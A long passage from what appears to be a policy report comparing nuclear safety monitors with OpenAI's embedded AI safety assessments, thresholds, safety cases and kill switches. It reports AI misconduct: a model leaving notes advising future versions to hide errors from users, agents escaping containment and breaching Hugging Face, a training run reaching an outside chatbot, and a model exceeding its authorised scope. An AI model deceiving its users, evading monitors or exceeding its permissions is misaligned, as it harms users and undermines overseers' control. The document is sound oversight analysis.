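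The order of 24 October 1996 required Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling safety concerns raised by workers and preventing retaliation against them, and to pay an outside organisation to oversee how it carried out the plan. The NRC again had to approve the choice, and the order barred from the team anyone who had been directly involved in the Millstone work they would oversee. In 1997 the NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included Billie Garde, a lawyer known for representing nuclear whistleblowers, whom a utility choosing freely would probably not have picked.

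Little Harbor interviewed workers in confidence and examined how the company had handled individual complaints. It reported to both the company and the NRC, and discussed its findings at public meetings near the plant. In August 1997 managers ended the contracts of two people who worked on motor-operated valves and had raised concerns. Little Harbor criticised how the company had handled the case, and the company set up a board of executives to review proposed dismissals and other discipline before they took effect. A monitor who visited once a year might not have learned of the case until long after the two had left.

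The October order had no fixed end date. Oversight would last until the NRC judged that the company's performance showed it had corrected the conditions behind the order. In 1998 Little Harbor told the NRC that the working environment had improved enough for Unit 3 to restart, and the commissioners voted that June to allow it. The NRC kept the monitor in place until March 1999, which gave the agency some months to see whether managers slipped back once the reactor was earning money again.

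It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Little Harbor. Northeast Utilities had also hired Bruce Kenyon to run its nuclear business in 1996, and NRC inspectors were at the plant throughout. But the monitors gave the commissioners evidence about fear among the staff that inspectors checking equipment could not easily collect. They also gave Kenyon a reason to act on it quickly, since each month of delay meant another month without income from the plant.

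### Yearly assessments at Davis-Besse

The NRC used a looser arrangement at Davis-Besse. When it allowed the reactor to restart on 8 March 2004, after the discovery of the hole in its lid, it ordered FENOC to have outside organisations assess the plant every year for five years. The assessments had to cover operations, engineering, the corrective action program and safety culture, including whether staff felt free to raise concerns.

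FENOC chose and paid the assessors. Ninety days before each assessment, it had to tell the NRC's regional office who they were, what qualified them and what they planned to examine. Within 45 days of finishing, it had to send the NRC the results and its plans for dealing with any problems. The teams usually included staff from other utilities, and the NRC put the reports on its public record. Unlike at Millstone, the assessors did not need the NRC's approval, though the regional office had the 90 days before the assessment to object to any of them.

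The reactor was already running, so a poor assessment would embarrass FENOC and bring more inspections but would not directly keep the plant closed. The order suited a company whose reforms the NRC had already examined and wanted to last. Because the assessments covered the same four subjects each year, readers could also see whether a weakness had come back.

Assessors who work from a fixed list of subjects can miss trouble elsewhere in the company. In 2006 a consultant working on FirstEnergy's insurance claim wrote that the hole had formed much faster than FENOC had told the NRC. FENOC did not promptly give the report to the NRC. The agency learned of it in 2007, demanded an explanation and issued another order, which covered how the company shared information. The yearly assessors had no particular reason to look at an insurance dispute.

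There is some evidence that the plant had changed. In 2010, after the assessments had ended, staff found cracks in about a third of the nozzles in the replacement lid, which had been in service for only six years. This time they were looking for cracks during a planned inspection, and the company repaired them before restarting the plant.

### A public committee at Diablo Canyon

California has a permanent outside body, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, at a nuclear plant on its central coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The plant had cost several billion dollars more than PG&E first expected, and state officials did not want customers to pay for all of it. In a 1988 settlement, PG&E agreed to be paid according to how much electricity the plant produced. This protected customers if the reactors ran badly, but it also gave PG&E a strong reason to keep them running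 when caution might call for a shutdown. The settlement therefore created the committee.

The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one of the committee's three members for a three-year term. PG&E originally helped nominate candidates, but the state later ended that role. Members have included Robert Budnitz, who once ran the NRC's research office, and Per Peterson, a Berkeley nuclear engineering professor who also helped found the reactor company Kairos Power. PG&E's customers pay for the committee through their electricity rates, so the company cannot save money by cutting the committee's budget.

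The committee can ask for operating records, visit the plant and question its managers. It has its own consultants and lawyer. It holds public meetings near the plant, usually three times a year, where residents can question the members and PG&E's staff. Each year it sends a report to PG&E, the state's utility regulator and the officials who appoint the committee. PG&E replies in writing to each recommendation, and the committee publishes the replies. The committee has no authority over PG&E's staff and cannot stop a reactor.

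The committee's annual reports have consistently concluded that PG&E runs the plant safely. That may be true, but thirty years of the same conclusion make it hard to tell how much difference the committee has made. Its main contribution is probably that PG&E has to explain itself in public to people who have read the records and will still be there next year. The state's regulator decided to keep the committee after the settlement's rate arrangement ended.

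AI developers could accept a body like this without any federal law. The California attorney general already has an agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring and is suing the company over the Hugging Face breach. Diablo Canyon's committee came out of a settlement with the same office.

### OpenAI's pilot

Outside groups had tested OpenAI's models for years before the pilot, mostly by sending questions to a nearly finished model. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved anything they published, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. In June 2026, METR (2026) noted that its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

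After the Hugging Face breach, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a model's final version was not enough. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider cannot learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

OpenAI accepted part of this argument in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before assessors published them.

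On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
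- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than to assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

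Apollo has the hardest task. It must assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during OpenAI's internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

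For this work, Apollo can use relevant code and training data, read the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, and question versions of the model saved partway through training. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material would make the company look bad.

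Rules about conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

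Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish any it found. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report this and explain how it limited its conclusions. A rule against publishing hearsay is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, but the request for confirmation could also help managers work out who had talked.

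Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each of these staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

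Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal. The restriction on internal models is serious because the agents in the Hugging Face breach included models that were not public. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go first to its contact there, then to executives, and finally to the SSC.

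The pilot's publication terms are still better than the old ones. Apollo now has a right to publish unfavourable findings, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these effects an essential part of the agreement.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

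On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics say the pilot falls far short of that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the pilot with a proposal METR had made in October, under which assessors would ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work in the pilot would be narrower than the proposal.

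Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Searching Slack might have led an assessor to the team that noticed the agents' messages in May, whereas an assessor who could talk only to approved staff would have had to know whom to ask.

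Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet in its September document OpenAI had asked for something close to this, a check on whether staff kept to the conditions in a safety case. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example, but under the pilot it will study a training run instead.

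OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, and six weeks is a sensible length for a first attempt. But it does not answer the complaint, because Altman promised the access employees have, and the pilot might only approach that later. OpenAI tied the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the Accord asks for much less than Altman promised.

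The argument became more heated in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly accused OpenAI of not giving assessors the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had treated one part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

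Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. But Meinke's concern makes sense given Apollo's task. A model can learn a bad behavior at one stage of training and show it at another, and the claim that no model has misbehaved during internal use covers far more than a single run. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

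At Millstone, a dispute like this would have gone to the NRC. The SSC is the closest substitute, and at least Transluce has a right to appeal to it. How the committee handles the first appeal will be good evidence of whether it can judge disputes between the company and its assessors impartially.

### Anthropic's pledge

Altman's promise was a response to one from Anthropic. When Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, he committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with employee-level access. In mid-November NPR still described the programme as something Anthropic had said it would set up.

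In the meantime, METR published an assessment on 5 November of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. This is an important subject for an outside group to report on, and more sensitive than what most product tests cover. But the assessment does not show that Anthropic has kept its pledge, because a company can give evaluators a lot of information without letting them work there as employees do.

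The following table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chose the reviewers | Who paid | What they could see | Who received the reports | What became public | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, equipment | Company, with NRC approval | Company | A sample of safety systems and their records | NRC and company at the same time | Findings sent to the NRC | Completion before each restart |
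| Millstone, employee concerns | Company, with NRC approval | Company | Workers, complaint files, management's responses | NRC and company | Reports and public meetings | NRC decision in March 1999 |
| Davis-Besse | Company, after notice to the NRC | Company | Operations, engineering, corrective action, safety culture | Company, then the NRC | Reports sent to the NRC | Five-year term |
| Diablo Canyon | Three state officials | PG&E's customers | Plant, records, managers | State officials and PG&E | Annual reports, meetings, PG&E's replies | Still running |
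| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; unclear for the others | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI; the SSC gets Transluce's full findings | Assessors' reports, after redaction | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Anthropic's pledge | Unclear | Unclear | Employee-level access, as promised | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Few assessors, many connections

The Hugging Face inquiry showed how few assessors are available. Mother Jones reports that three researchers had six days on site, first two days and then two more visits, which gave them at most 18 person-days to understand what hundreds of agents had done. The researchers acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often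 wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Apollo's team has far more time, about 500 working days if six people work full time for four months. But the four pilots cover only one company, and they draw on much of the small group of organisations with experience of this work. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each wanted the same by the Accord's deadlines, they would compete for the same people, some of whom the developers probably also want to hire. The NRC, by contrast, could approve a monitor for Millstone from a pool that included engineers at dozens of utilities, the Navy and large consulting firms.

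In a small field, assessors also have past ties to the companies they assess. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo, according to the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined OpenAI's board in September. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and must now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages behavior very similar to scheming. The NRC's rules for Little Harbor would have barred people from overseeing work they had taken part in.

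These connections do not show that anyone's judgment is poor. Some of them are the reason these researchers understand the problem, and Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI suggests that it is not a captive auditor. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An AI developer could go a little further by following the Millstone rule for individuals. Apollo could then still assess OpenAI, but the researchers who had worked on OpenAI's anti-scheming training could not assess that training.

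Financial ties raise a similar question. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no fee for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space. METR relies mainly on donations. Apollo markets a monitoring tool called Watcher, and AI developers are obvious customers for it. Goodfire may have the most at stake, since Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

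Assessors can refuse payment from AI companies, but then only groups with generous donors can do the work, and those donors will not pay for a permanent team at every developer. The nuclear arrangements suggest that who can replace the reviewer matters more than whether the company pays. Northeast Utilities paid Little Harbor but could not replace it with a friendlier firm without the NRC's approval. A committee of an AI developer's board could take that role by approving the assessors and their fees and requiring a written explanation before management ended a contract. Diablo Canyon's method of charging customers for the review would be harder to copy because no regulator sets the price of AI services such as ChatGPT.

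METR has already tried a way to stretch the supply of assessors. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and one public report on them all, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. One team could then learn from several companies, much as INPO's inspectors do. METR could publish only the private information that the participants approved.

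### Reports to directors

Transluce reports directly to a board committee, the SSC, and can raise concerns with it. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including what Transluce cannot publish about internal models. This is better than the usual route in the nuclear cases. The NRC's orders at Millstone and Davis-Besse directed reports to the company and the regulator, and did not require anyone to brief the directors separately. At Peach Bottom, directors had to ask INPO for its opinion.

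OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors cover oversight and dispute resolution, so the others may also be able to appeal to the SSC. An appeal over access reaches the committee only when an assessor is already in a dispute with the company, so it is a poor substitute for a report. Apollo's findings would be especially useful to the directors because they concern whether models could deceive the staff whose reports the SSC relies on. The committee could ask for Apollo's unredacted report at the same time as management gets it. It should also hear from Apollo in person, because a finding that a claim "could not be assessed" may need a long explanation.

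### When the company needs the assessor's answer

An assessor invited by a company can find many of the same things as a monitor ordered by a regulator. Apollo's researchers probably understand their subject as well as Sargent & Lundy's engineers understood pumps, and staff may be franker with an assessor the company invited than with a monitor imposed by the government. Companies can also invite assessors before a disaster, whereas the NRC ordered monitors at Millstone and Davis-Besse only after years of failure.

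The two arrangements have different effects when the assessor cannot reach a clear answer. At Millstone, the company had to prove that it had improved, so the reactors stayed shut while there was doubt. If Little Harbor had reported that it could not tell whether workers were afraid, Northeast Utilities would have had a strong reason to give it more interviews and files. If Apollo reports that it cannot tell whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, the pilot's published terms do not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. A company in that position may prefer an inconclusive report to a thorough one.

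Confidential conversations were also central to Little Harbor's work, and invited assessors at OpenAI do not have them. Little Harbor was at Millstone because workers had learned to keep quiet, and it could hardly have measured their fear by interviewing people management had chosen. An OpenAI employee thinking of approaching Apollo now has to consider the dismissals of the three safety researchers and the rule that includes the company in the conversation. An executive board like Millstone's to review dismissals, with an outside member, would help reassure such employees.

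A court or legislature could require AI developers to accept monitors on the same terms as Millstone. OpenAI could act sooner, because the SSC can already halt a release. The committee could announce that it will not approve the next major model until Apollo has reported on its four claims and the company has responded in writing to every gap. Management would then have a reason to provide the logs, the staff and perhaps the Slack messages, because withholding them would delay the model.

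Making a release depend on Apollo would also put six researchers under heavy commercial pressure. Executives with a launch date would want a quick and favourable answer, and the researchers might hope to be invited back. Little Harbor faced the same pressure from a utility that was losing money every day, but it also reported to the NRC. Apollo would need similar protection from the SSC, which would have to be willing to hold back a finished model while the assessors kept working.

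## Reviewing fast-changing models with less well-defined hazards

Before a committee holds back a model, its members need to know how serious a finding is. Nuclear reviewers can compare a finding with the accidents a plant must survive, with an estimate of how likely the reactor core is to melt, and with the operating limits in the plant's licence. AI developers have written thresholds for what a model can do, but there is no agreed list of AI accidents or agreed estimate of how likely they are. Developers also replace their models so quickly that a committee that met as often as a utility's would see most of them only after release.

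### What nuclear reviewers measure against

A plant's design basis includes the accidents and natural events, such as earthquakes and floods, that it must withstand without endangering the public. In one of the harshest cases, engineers must assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks in two, the plant loses grid power at the same moment, and a piece of safety equipment also fails. They then calculate whether the emergency pumps would still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. If a test shows that a pump delivers less water than they assumed, they can redo the calculation and compare the new temperature with the limit.

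The list of accidents a plant is designed to withstand can be wrong. The tsunami that struck Fukushima in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner had prepared for. Before the Three Mile Island accident, designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks like the one that occurred there.

Probabilistic risk assessment covers more combinations of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. Both emergency generators then fail 2 times in 1,000, and in a tenth of those cases the crew can't restore power before the core overheats. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 6 in a million. Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such routes to get the plant's core damage frequency.

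NRC staff use 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for the total estimated frequency of core damage, and 1 in 100,000 for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early. If all 95 US reactors were at the first benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 105 years on average. The totals are rough and leave out whatever the analysts didn't think of. They are most useful for ranking problems. The NRC also calculates how close real events came to damaging a core, so a reviewer can learn that a valve failure that seemed minor was more dangerous than a dramatic fire.

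The limit on emergency diesel generators shows how technical specifications turn this analysis into instructions. Most reactors have two of these generators, and both must work whenever the reactor is running. If one fails, the standard wording sets these deadlines, counted from the failure:

1. Within 1 hour, and every 8 hours after that, the crew confirms that power is available from the grid.
2. Within 24 hours, it shows that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or starts it to prove that it works.
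3. Within 72 hours, it repairs the broken generator.
4. If it misses a deadline, it shuts the reactor down within 6 hours and has it cold within 36.

If both generators fail, the crew has two hours to restore one. Nobody has to argue that the plant is in danger, because the NRC and the utility settled that question when they wrote the licence.

The 72-hour limit came from engineers' judgment in the 1970s about how long a repair should take and how unlikely an accident was in the meantime. Many utilities later used risk assessments to persuade the NRC to allow 14 days. When a plant is about to miss a deadline and a shutdown would be riskier than waiting, the utility can ask the NRC for a little more time, and the agency publishes its decision.

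### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it must also have them during development.

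In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The framework gives no number for "many". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical, following the cautious approach it had taken with biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

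Rating the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took considerable judgment because its test results were mixed. It exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It also found unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, though a company in more of a hurry could have cited the 15 unsolved challenges to justify the lower rating of High.

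Analysts can't turn a success rate of 53.5% into a yearly chance of disaster without knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much damage the rest would do. OpenAI told California that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times. Nobody can rank those cases by how close they came to catastrophe, whereas the NRC can rank a failed valve that way.

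The self-improvement threshold is more exact, but OpenAI may learn too late that a model has crossed it. One sign that a model is Critical is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time staff confirmed this, the company would have released several more models.

Other leading developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes rules for when to test models and conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. Such a condition is useful only if the company has defined which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had not done so for its Critical level. Its framework requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI had intended to do before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI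 designated Astra as Critical without having updated the framework, four days after restarting its largest training run.

OpenAI can answer that the framework doesn't say where the safeguards must appear, and that the company had publicly described its new controls in August, including isolated test environments, tighter network access and more monitoring. These are sensible measures, but the people who chose them had an important model waiting, whereas a nuclear utility has to decide how many generators it needs before one of them breaks.

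### Safety cases as a design basis

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more thorough kind of document in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of argument that safety-critical industries have traditionally relied on (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). British nuclear operators must have safety cases under their site licences. In the United States, a plant's final safety analysis report serves much of the same purpose.

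The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the early guidelines. Staff should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find ways out, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also track how often models recognise a test, and stop a run if this happens too often. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

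By November the requirement covered individual jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they may not be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case will do little if the researchers who want to run the job can approve it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes boards and regulators among the intended readers, and either would be harder to satisfy than those researchers.

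Anthropic's first safety case on misaligned behaviour, for Claude Opus 4, took six months, drew on hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages (Bowman 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). It identified nine representative routes to catastrophe. Most of that work should carry over to the next model, but a safety case of that quality takes too long for directors to expect a new one for every release.

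The bigger difference from a design basis is that the company chooses which dangers its safety case covers. A utility has to analyze the broken pipe even if the calculation is awkward. The writers of a safety case can also start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe.

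A safety case could therefore include a design basis but not replace it. Directors would approve the design basis, a short list of incidents that every training and testing environment must withstand, and each safety case would have to cover every incident on it. The list might include an agent that finds an unknown flaw in its sandbox, agents that secretly cooperate, a model that knows it is being tested, and an attacker with a stolen password. As in nuclear design, each case would also assume one extra failure, so the environment would have to contain the agent even with one safeguard switched off.

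OpenAI has already run something like one of these tests. According to Business Today, it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, though the engineers knew what had happened when they built the system. An outside assessor could write the next test and keep its contents from them.

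### Release dates and meeting dates

Utility boards' nuclear committees meet about four times a year, and the old licences allowed offsite review committees to meet as few as two times a year. That schedule suits reactors because most major work waits for refuelling outages, which happen every 18 to 24 months. A quarterly committee therefore meets six to eight times between outages.

OpenAI's models change far faster. In June 2026, METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. The table takes later dates from OpenAI's list of releases and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It assumes that one committee meets on the 15th of March, June, September and December, and another only in June and December.

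| 2026 release | Date | Days until the quarterly committee met | Days until the half-yearly committee met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 68 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 12 | 103 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 77 | 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 28 | 28 |

The six launches spanned 131 days, an average of one every 26 days. At that rate, OpenAI would release models about 21 times during an 18-month fuel cycle. To meet six times between launches, as a utility's committee does between refuellings, a committee would have to meet about every four days. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). The half-yearly committee would first discuss the model eight days before that date.

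Some of these launches were cheaper versions of a model that directors might already have discussed, and a committee could reasonably skip some of them. But a model's price is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model, succeeded in 50.5% of the browser attacks, almost as often as Astra.

Incidents can move too fast for directors to respond first. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Directors could not have responded that quickly even by calling an emergency meeting, and a quarterly committee's next regular meeting was 86 days away.

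The monitoring worked well, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This led to confusion over whether it should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In August OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that rule applied here, as its wording suggests, the run went on for about two hours too long.

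This run would also have failed the test of whether it could withstand one extra failure. The network settings let the model out, the automatic stop failed, and stopping the run then depended on people who weren't sure what to do.

### Limits approved in advance

Directors can't act within 30 minutes, so they would approve limits beforehand, each with a condition, an automatic hold and a deadline. They would then spend their meetings on the cases in which staff missed a deadline or asked for an exception. The limits below are illustrative. The 30-minute deadline comes from OpenAI's August rule, and the other times are guesses that a company would need to test.

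| Condition | Immediate effect | Time allowed | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious alert that may be false | Run continues with a person watching | 30 minutes to show it is false | Run stops automatically |
| Agent reaches a system outside its test environment | Run stops | 3 days to find the cause | All runs in similar environments stop |
| Monitoring does not cover a run | No new tasks start | 1 hour to restore it | Run stops automatically |
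| Model reaches a threshold that has no written safeguards | No new uses of the model | 14 days for directors to approve safeguards | Training stops |
| Model exceeds its authority too often in release tests | No release | None | Hold stays unless directors grant an exception |

Management could tighten a limit at any time, but only directors could loosen one. A senior executive could extend a deadline once, after writing to the committee's chair to explain why, much as a utility asks the NRC for more time. At OpenAI, the SSC could probably approve such limits under its existing authority over safety and security. Other companies' boards would have to delegate that power.

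At each meeting the directors would see how many holds there had been, how long they lasted, who had asked for extensions, and which limits had never triggered and so may be too loose. A limit that triggers every day may be catching a real problem, or may be so badly set that staff have learned to work around it.

OpenAI can now impose automatic holds. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that gives each research job an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the system that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system cancels the job, the output ends within 35 seconds, regardless of what the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, no job can proceed. Control Room can't prevent a model from trying something dangerous, and a model could do harm in those 35 seconds. The Insider's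 *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

The approach fits training better than use by employees. During training, the model works in an environment that should have no live internet connection, so any outside contact is a clear breach. Employees using a model may give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese). Outside connections are then routine, so the limits would have to cover particular actions, such as turning off a monitor or sending data to an unapproved address.

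### The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times in 2026, which makes it possible to check what advance limits would have changed.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it explained a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

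A limit on outside connections would have made the most difference here. In late May, a team saw models reaching the open internet, so the hold would have begun then, before the attack. Staff would only have needed to report what they had seen, without working out how the separate warning signs fitted together, which was the step they missed.

In September, advance limits would have helped less, because OpenAI already had a rule and failed to carry it out. Control Room is a better answer to that failure than a committee's approval. After shutting the run down, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. None of the limits in the table would have required such a broad halt so soon, so executives should remain free to stop more than the rules require. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. During the halt, OpenAI launched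 GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Those models had probably finished their tests by then, but directors could fairly have asked whether a gap in the company's containment cast doubt on the results.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was probably an expensive decision, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back and describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, with oversight by the SSC.

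OpenAI announced the pauses as the company's own decisions, and it isn't publicly known whether the SSC asked for any of them or for the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. Management acted well in this case without a limit set by directors, but a limit would have made it possible to check the next decision. "Not reliably" could mean that a model exceeded its authority in one test in five or one in five thousand. Without a figure approved beforehand, executives could accept a failure rate in GPT-6.3 that they had refused in GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report, and directors could have asked to see its results and GPT-6.1's on the same test.

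### Gaming, stale limits and rewriting

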